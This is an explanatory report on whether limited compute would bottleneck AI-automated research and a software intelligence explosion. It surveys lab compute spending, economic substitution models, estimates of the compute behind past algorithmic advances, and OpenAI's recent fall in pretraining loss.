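A laboratory uses most of its research compute to run experiments at various sizes, generate training data and train models it never releases. The rest goes into training the models it does release.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on serving users, according to Epoch AI. These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The documents list $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research costs spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion, for a total of $5 billion. The figures exclude what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

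OpenAI didn't report the cost of its final training runs, so Epoch AI estimated it model by model. The largest was GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s between 90 and 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Values near the middle of these ranges give about $390 million, and the extremes give $130 million and $1.2 billion. For most of the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it into a cost.

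*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese companies that had to publish their spending when they went public.

| Company and period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
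| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The share is small at all three, though they differ greatly in size. The exact percentages are less reliable. If OpenAI had spread its research costs over three years, its total would be $6 billion and its share 8%. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%.

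Companies that follow the leaders might spend a larger share of their compute on final runs, because they can copy what already works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this idea and Z.ai doesn't, so Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

Anthropic's records for 2026 suggest the same. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital) cites the company's chief science officer as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That many operations would cost about $225 million on H100s running at a quarter of their peak speed, at $2 an hour each, which is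 at most 5% of what Anthropic spent on research and development compute in those six months. Several such runs would probably still leave most of the money for other work.

Anthropic has also begun to publish how it divides its research compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In one week of July 2026, about 6% went to safety work and about 12% to research and development that AI systems carried out themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. That week may not be typical, since a large training run could change the proportions considerably.

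## Economic models of research with limited compute

Anthropic's AI systems already do some of the company's research on their own. If AI becomes as good at research as people, a laboratory could run thousands or millions of artificial researchers, but its supply of chips would still grow only as fast as factories and power plants allow. Economists have tried to calculate how much faster research would then go. The extreme case is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and progress keeps accelerating without extra hardware.

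### A formula with two inputs

Most of these calculations start from a formula that economists also use for factories and whole economies:

research effort = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is research compute and L is labour, human or artificial, with both set to 1 at today's levels. The weight a reflects how much of today's research depends on compute, and ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and adding a lot of one helps little without more of the other. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

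Suppose a is 0.5, ρ is −0.4 and labour grows 100-fold while compute stays at 1. L^ρ falls from 1 to 0.16, the sum in the brackets falls from 1 to 0.58, and raising that to the power of −2.5 gives 3.9. A hundred times the labour therefore produces only about four times the research effort. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and effort approaches 5.7 times today's level.

| ρ | Elasticity | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 100,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
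|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 316 | None |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 25 | 18,000 | None |

The results also depend on the weight a, which should roughly equal compute's share of a company's research budget if the company spends its money sensibly. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts that share at about two thirds for OpenAI. With that weight, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4 and from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2. At ρ = 0 there is still no ceiling, but 100 times the labour raises effort only 4.6-fold.

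### Estimating the elasticity from prices

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to measure the elasticity for AI research. Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering 27 combinations of company and year.

The method relies on how companies respond to prices. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and laboratories respond by using 100 times as much of it per employee, the elasticity is 2, because 100 is 10². If they use only about three times as much, the elasticity is 0.5. For a company that minimises its costs, the relationship is

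ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

where w is the wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity. Plotting the left side against ln(w/r) should give a line with slope σ.

The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Because researchers may need larger experiments as the best models grow, Whitfill and Wu also estimated a second version. It replaced research compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, calculated by dividing research compute by the compute used for training. The elasticity was then −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

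The two versions give different results because they use different prices. One uses the price of an arithmetic operation. Operations became much cheaper relative to wages while compute took up a growing share of laboratories' spending, as one would expect if compute were replacing labour. The other uses the price of an experiment near the size of the largest models. These experiments became more expensive because the models grew faster than the price of an operation fell. If that price halves but a training run needs eight times as many operations, the run costs four times as much. If laboratories spend a growing share of their budgets on compute even as these experiments become more expensive, they probably can't easily replace it with labour.

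Noise in the data doesn't explain the gap. Even after allowing for uncertainty in every input, the 95% ranges are roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for the first version and up to 0.7 for the second. Whitfill and Wu note that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the answer. The answer did change, which counts against the first version but doesn't show that the second is right.

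The second version also has the more serious data problem. No laboratory published its research compute for the whole period, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Other inputs are also rough, since the staff counts include people who do no research, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and each company's mix of GPUs is partly guesswork.

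One commenter on an earlier version calculated that the method implies OpenAI spent about $30 million on research compute over 2023 and 2024, although the company spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. Such an undercount doesn't bias the slope if it is unrelated to relative prices, but it suggests that the data miss most of the research. Another commenter questioned whether laboratories minimise costs at all, guessing that doubling Anthropic's researchers would help much more than doubling its GPUs, even though the company spends more on GPUs. Difficulty hiring quickly or discounts on large chip orders could produce this pattern and distort both estimates.

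### Davidson's case for a high ceiling

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, concluded that AI improving AI could overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The report assumed ρ = 0. Epoch AI objected that compute and labour may be complements. It cited Oberfield and Raval's estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing was 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4.

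Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries are a poor guide to AI research. Those estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings between about 2 and 100 when a is 0.5. The studies typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas artificial researchers could be smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

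Studies over longer periods tend to find values of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because companies need years to reorganise production around a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers could do this in days or weeks.

Davidson gives more weight to the ceilings themselves. A ceiling of 6 means that, with today's chips, even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could speed up progress at most sixfold. Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 implausible, and doubts one below 30, because such researchers could think of better ideas, run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. AI could also improve by several routes, such as better tools around an existing model, so compute would cap progress only if it limited all of them.

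Davidson infers from this that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, so limited compute would slow an explosion mainly in its later stages. Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance that software improvements alone could, in under a year, match the gain from using 100,000 times as much training compute.

The argument about ceilings depends on Davidson's judgement and on conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could simply believe the ceiling is low. The argument is also sensitive to a, the weight on compute. If a is two thirds, a ρ of −0.2 gives a ceiling of 7.6, which Davidson would consider too low, and a ceiling of 30 would require a ρ of about −0.12. If Davidson's intuition about the ceiling is right, compute and labour are therefore easier to substitute than Davidson assumed. If ρ is in fact −0.2, we should expect limited compute to slow research much sooner.

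### Running the formula backwards

Critics of the low ceilings point out that the same formula gives strange results for the past. The compute available for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet appeared, and the number of researchers by three or four. If ρ = −0.4 and the field had a thousandth of today's labour in 2012, the formula implies that ten times as many researchers would have sped up progress by only about 1.5%, which is hard to believe of a young field with few people in it.

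The formula is symmetrical, so it also limits what compute can achieve. If today's AI researchers had only an abacus, someone could set both inputs to 1 and wrongly conclude that modern GPUs would make progress at most 5.7 times as fast. The formula also implies that laboratories should spend a smaller share of their money on compute as it gets cheaper, but that share has grown.

One answer is that the formula needs a sensible starting point. Laboratories today pay very high salaries and also want more chips, which suggests that neither researchers nor chips are the only bottleneck. Researchers with an abacus would hardly benefit from more colleagues, so equal weights would be the wrong starting point for them. This answers the abacus objection but not the one about 2012, because the calculation for 2012 does start from today's weights.

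The number of large experiments fits history better than raw compute does. Training runs have grown along with the chips, so this number has not grown by orders of magnitude, and running the formula back to 2012 no longer gives an absurd result. This measure also explains why compute takes up more of the budget, since laboratories have to buy more of it to keep the number of large experiments constant.

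A harder case for the sceptics is an imaginary company with all of OpenAI's chips but employees who think ten times more slowly. Critics of the low ceilings expect it to progress perhaps ten times more slowly, and find it suspicious that extra speed should stop helping just at the human level. In the formula with ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, the benefit of extra speed falls off more gradually. The slow company would progress at about a quarter of the normal pace, and one with employees ten times faster than normal would progress at 2.4 times the normal pace. Sceptics can defend those numbers, although a quarter seems high for a company whose staff would need weeks to code an ordinary experiment.

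### Whether better methods also make experiments cheaper

Even without a ceiling, research can slow down if ideas get harder to find. Economists describe this with the returns to research, r, where doubling cumulative research effort makes software 2^r times as efficient. If AI does all the research and r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency, so the next doubling takes less time and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows.

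*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) reviews the evidence and cites Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

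But those estimates come from a period when laboratories were adding both people and chips. If compute is fixed, its share is two thirds and ρ = 0, research effort grows only a third as fast as labour. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide the estimates by three and get roughly 0.4 to 0.6. On this calculation, an explosion does not happen even at an elasticity of exactly 1, where the formula has no ceiling.

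The calculation assumes, however, that better software doesn't increase the number of experiments a laboratory can run. Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 10 experiments a week, and a new method halves the compute needed for the same result. The laboratory can now run 20 experiments a week and twice as many artificial researchers. Both inputs have doubled on the same chips, so dividing by three is no longer justified.

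This works only if researchers can keep learning from models of the same capability. If they have to experiment on models close in size to the newest and largest ones, the efficiency gain goes into more capable models and the number of experiments stays the same. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a related difficulty, that some new methods give their full benefit only in large training runs.

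Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is strong evidence against an elasticity near zero, at which no number of extra researchers could have made up for the lost experiments. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of, say, 0.7, because the number of researchers grew a lot over the same period. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They think the limited data rule out a software intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody yet knows whether they must.

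### Newer models and a first test

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much each improvement in AI currently raises research effort, so that they don't have to choose a value for ρ. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Making training methods 2.7 times as efficient raises the score by about 6.5 points. For progress to accelerate without more hardware or people, those 6.5 points must raise research effort at least 2.7-fold, or about 15% per point.

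The best available estimate is around 9% per point, based on Anthropic engineers' reports that their productivity rose fourfold while the company's models improved by 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the gain. An engineer's productivity is also only one part of research effort, so the true figure is probably below 9%, though it has been rising. Crossing the threshold would take roughly a tenfold increase in research effort over a 16-point improvement.

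Later reports from Anthropic show why the distinction between productivity and research effort matters. According to O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's overall rate of progress doubled between October 2025 and October 2026, while staff informally reported a twelvefold gain in productivity. O'Shei attributes the gap to experiments, which need chips, electricity and data however quickly their code is written.

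The formula is consistent with that explanation but doesn't determine how strong the bottleneck is. If twelve times the labour doubles the pace, ρ is about −0.8 when compute has a weight of a half, and about −0.2 when it has a weight of two thirds. If the true gain in productivity was only fourfold, ρ is exactly 0 with equal weights. Some of the benefit may also not have appeared yet, since new methods take time to reach a finished model.

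*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) questions the simple formula that treats all labour as one quantity, which implies that enough first-year students could replace one of the world's best AI researchers. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more and more tasks.

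An explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. Tadepalli calculated a return for each, comparable to r, and both must exceed 1. In the central estimate, the return is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, because efficiency has improved by about 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale while research labour has grown by 0.86. Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

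Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The model uses compute only to run artificial researchers and assumes that experiments need none. The result therefore leaves out the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure, and including it would presumably lower the 49%.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), by contrast, first calculates whether improvements in AI strengthen or weaken from one generation to the next. It then treats chips and electricity as a separate limit on the capability that anyone can actually use. Software could therefore reach a new level in theory before there are enough data centres to run it.

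In Burtsev's example, AI far beyond human level needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI. If the world has twice the compute it needs when it reaches human-level AI, hardware becomes the limit before AI gets far beyond that level. If it has eight times as much as it needs, software remains the limit in his scenario. These figures are illustrative, and the assumed growth in compute, about 28% a year, is very low by current standards. In the first case, compute would still have to grow 50-fold, which would take almost 16 years at that rate but less than four if compute kept tripling every year.

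Cunningham and colleagues also consider what happens when compute is not fixed. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which make AI more capable still. This loop could keep progress accelerating even if software alone couldn't, but its pace would be limited by how fast construction can proceed.

### The data that could settle the question

The most direct test would be for laboratories to randomly give some research teams more compute, more labour or both, and compare the teams' progress. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill proposed randomising compute budgets and testing how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Running such tests at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, so only a few companies could do it.

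Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead of people in these experiments, which would make them cheaper. Asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice of both would be cheaper still. Their answers could help estimate the weight of compute, but would be little help in estimating ρ. With equal weights, doubling the labour raises effort by 38% if ρ is −0.4 and by 45% if it is 0.4, a difference few managers could judge. With 100 times the labour, effort rises 4-fold if ρ is −0.4 and 25-fold if it is 0.4. An experiment with AI agents could test increases of that size, because a laboratory can start 100 copies of an agent far more easily than it can hire 100 times as many people.

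Companies could also publish records they already have. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring laboratories to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running these systems. OpenAI has said only that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, without saying how large that share is. In Tadepalli's model, the most valuable figure would be how quickly the leading AI models are becoming cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

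## How much compute past improvements in algorithms needed

The economic models of how far compute limits research need an estimate of how much compute it takes to find a new method. Papers on past methods allow a rough estimate, since most describe the experiments behind them. According to Epoch AI, such methods reduce the training compute required for a given capability several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more.

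### A catalogue of 36 methods

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, identified 36 pretraining methods used in two openly documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their predecessors. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Barnett chose methods that the developers had used, whether or not other researchers often cited them.

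For each method, Barnett added up the training operations for every model trained for the original paper, including those used only for comparison. He also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips used. The table converts some of his figures into H100s. The last column assumes that one H100 runs at a quarter of its peak speed.

| Method | What it does | Operations | Hardware used, in H100s | Time on one H100 |
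|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 | 10 hours |
| Transformer (2017) | The design behind today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 | 2 days |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers inside a model in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 | 6 days |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads the memory needs of training over many GPUs | Negligible | 50 | – |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Cuts memory traffic in one part of the model | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 | 29 days |

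Nine of the 36 methods took almost no operations to develop. Many of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can check the result without training a whole model. They can still require a lot of hardware, since a method for coordinating hundreds of GPUs, for instance, needs a short test on hundreds of GPUs.

Excluding the nine, the number of operations needed to develop a new method rose 2.5-fold a year (95% range 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware used rose 2.1-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers' spending per method must have roughly doubled each year.

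Barnett then asked which methods researchers could still have developed under a cap on compute. Either a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2 (2019) or a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. He concluded that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and he expects the same of export controls on chips.

### What the catalogue leaves out

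Barnett's count probably overstates the effect of a cap in one respect, because the researchers had no reason to save compute. Under a cap, they could have run smaller experiments, stopped unpromising ones sooner or let their machines run for longer.

Most of the other gaps make the figures too low instead. The papers describe what worked, and Barnett notes that failed attempts could have used a lot of compute. If nine ideas failed for each one that succeeded, and each used as much compute, the real figures would be ten times higher. A tenfold increase takes about two and a half years at the growth rate he found, so a cap would start to slow progress that much earlier.

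The conclusion also depends on the date. Barnett extends the trends to 2028 and gets a median of 10²⁴ operations per method, on hardware as fast as 1,000 H100s. Eight H100s would take about 16 years to perform that many operations. A cap that would have allowed half of past methods might therefore block most new ones, unless researchers found ways to test them with less compute. Barnett says caps at the 2028 level may slow progress, although they would still be 10 to 100 times below the compute that leading models used in 2025.

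Inventing a method also takes less compute than learning whether it works in a large model, and only some of the 36 papers include a large test. Scaling laws show how small experiments can mislead. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more text. It favoured bigger models too strongly, partly because the models they had tested were small. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022 with the "Chinchilla" rule, which says that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. The two rules gave similar results at the sizes Kaplan had tested, but the mistake wasted more compute as models grew.

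Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs in some cases, and may learn to do it better. If they do, large tests could become less necessary.

Each method counts once in the catalogue, whether it saved a few percent of the compute or most of it. Half of the methods could therefore account for much more or much less than half of the progress.

### Taking the improvements out again

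*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how much each method had contributed to gains in training efficiency. The aim was to explain an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

The researchers mainly used ablation experiments, which remove one component from a system and measure how much worse it gets. They took a small modern Transformer and replaced individual components, such as the rule for adjusting the weights or the method for recording word order, with older versions, one at a time. Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

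Most of the changes each cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes, including the switch from the LSTM design to the Transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements must partly overlap. Including other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenizers brought the total to about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

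The missing factor seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and compared how quickly their losses fell as compute grew. Undoing the improvements made since 2017 shifted the Transformer's curve but hardly changed its slope, which means those improvements save about the same proportion of compute at any size. The LSTM's curve had a different slope, so the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

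They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical scale for notable models in 2023. At that scale, the switch to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7 and everything else for 2.6, which multiply to about 3,360. That leaves only a 6.5-fold gap to the earlier estimate, which better data or methods outside the study might explain.

This is a long extrapolation, because the 2023 figure is more than 100,000 times the roughly 10¹⁷ operations needed to train a model with 29 million weights on 20 tokens of text per weight. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slope by 25% and found that the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule still accounted for most of the progress, but they warn that the exact multipliers are sensitive to the LSTM's slope. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs,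 so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the extrapolation suggests.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had also looked for changes in slope and judged them negligible. But they worked from published models, and newer models are usually larger, so it is hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. The experiments are better suited to separating the two, though they cover much smaller models.

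A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists many methods from DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that the ablations did not include, such as compressed attention caches and a newer optimiser called Muon. This is a fair criticism of applying the study to progress today, because Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 2023. A separate test is needed to find out whether the later methods also gain from scale.

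### Better data

Patel and Han (2026) ran one of the missing comparisons in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with different pairings of recipe and text. Because the training texts differed, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of on loss.

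With 10¹⁹ operations per model, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is well below most estimates for the largest models.

Patel and Han doubt that this result carries over to large models. A small model can hold little information, so the choice of training text matters, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. If the result did carry over, a lot of progress might be possible without much hardware, since automated researchers could test many ways of filtering text in small experiments. Patel and Han also think that compute savings are the wrong measure of much work on model design, because its main value was to let developers use more compute without training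 becoming unstable or running out of memory.

### When more compute makes an old idea better

When an algorithmic improvement is worth more at larger scale, it is hard to separate the contribution of the algorithm from that of the hardware. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage of current Transformers over LSTMs grows 2.2-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. Training runs get about 4.1 times larger each year, so by their calculation the advantage grows by about 63% a year from scale alone.

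Suppose a company trains the same Transformer with 1,000 times more compute and changes nothing else. Its methods have become about 11 times as efficient when measured against an LSTM, but haven't improved when measured against last year's Transformer. Both measurements are correct, but someone who attributed the 11-fold gain to a series of new discoveries would expect such gains to continue after the supply of chips stopped growing.

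This changes what Barnett's catalogue implies about caps on compute. The experiments in the original Transformer paper would take one H100 two days, yet most of the Transformer's benefit came from later, far larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, all the progress in algorithms they studied might be worth only a factor of 20 in compute. Under a cap, researchers could still invent a design as important as the Transformer but miss most of its benefit. They might also overlook the design if it performed no better than existing ones in small tests.

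In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that such algorithms make an explosion without new hardware less likely, but thinks the effect is small. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. To remove the effect of the bigger budget, it should run the new methods with 10²⁵ operations. They then match what the old methods achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a 2.5-fold gain. The two figures are close because the models are separated by only a year and a threefold increase in compute.

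The correction lowers the growth of efficiency by 24% on the logarithmic scale that the economic models use. It would reduce the lowest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the returns to research from 1.2 to 0.9, below the level at which progress accelerates. The highest would stay well above that level. The true correction could be smaller or larger, and Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data needed to calculate it.

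### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories use this measure in shared safety standards.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

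Compute growing at a steady rate would not produce this pattern. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, ten times the compute removed about 19% of the loss that a model could still avoid. Each further tenfold increase removes 19% of a smaller remainder, so the loss should fall more and more slowly. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) would have to grow 3.6-fold a year if it had been growing by 20% a year, which is ordinary in this industry. If it had been doubling every year, it would have to grow 128-fold a year.

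The earlier years were unusually slow. Mowshowitz notes in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. In that time OpenAI improved its models mainly through the training that follows pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that OpenAI concentrated on scaling up this later training, because doing it on a model as big as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or compute.

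In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, therefore interprets the sudden fall as OpenAI catching up. In gw's view, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but considers it the best explanation so far. It fits the timing well, and if it is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

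AI may also be speeding up the research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) credits AI with the doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress. Something similar could be happening at OpenAI, but a doubling would explain only a small part of a sevenfold change.

Some of the change could come from how it was measured. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress before 2026 and make the later fall look steeper. The sample of code is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

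Even if the fall is real, AI as a whole isn't necessarily improving seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. General measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index show no such break. METR hypothesised in December that the measures disagree because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model with weak pretraining might make up for it by writing out more steps before it answers.

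If OpenAI was catching up, it had the chips for larger runs but no working way to use them, so know-how was the bottleneck until early 2026. The spare compute then made the rapid fall in loss possible, and further falls would depend more on new chips. If better methods caused most of the fall, hardware limits progress less than the old trend suggested. OpenAI could largely settle which explanation is right by publishing each model's training compute beside its loss. If old and new models lie on a single curve, extra compute explains the fall. If the new models have lower losses for the same compute, better methods or data explain it. Training one model with the 2026 recipe on a 2024 compute budget would be an even cleaner test.

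### Giving researchers more or less compute at random

All of this evidence comes from past choices that researchers made for their own reasons. A team with a promising idea tends to get more chips, so its budget may be a result of its success as well as a cause. Assigning compute budgets at random, as Ho and Whitfill propose, would remove this problem, because the teams with large budgets would then be no better on average than the others.

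In a simple version of this experiment, 40 similar teams would have the same few months to improve the same starting model. Half would get ten times as much compute as the rest, and an independent group would measure how much each team had improved the model. If the teams with less compute did almost as well, compute would be a weak constraint on research. Adding researchers to half the teams at each compute level would also show how far labour can replace compute.

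The organisers would have to test every team's method in a training run larger than any the teams had used. Otherwise, a team with little compute might win with a trick that works only in small models. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at a quarter of its peak speed, 40 of these test runs would cost about $900,000 at 10²² operations each, and about $900 million at 10²⁵ operations each.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of this kind. Ho and Whitfill also proposed experiments on scale and data. Gundlach and colleagues have started on the scale experiments and Patel and Han on the data experiments, both using models far smaller than those the leading laboratories train.

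The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition in which people try to train a small model of fixed size to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Gundlach uses it to measure algorithmic progress in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, since the entrants document every record in full. The speedrun is a good record of what people can discover at a fixed scale. But the entrants decide how much compute to use in looking for improvements, so it can't show how much more they would have found with more compute.

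## What happened to laboratories and ideas without suitable hardware

Since October 2022, US trade policy has restricted which AI chips Chinese companies can buy, however good their research is. This is similar to an experiment that assigns compute to laboratories at random, which nobody has run. The history of computing allows a comparable test of ideas, because only some suited the chips of their time.

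### The US export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules. Its first rules on AI chips covered those that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia then made the H800 for China, essentially an H100 with slower links, and sold it there until BIS tightened the rules a year after issuing them.

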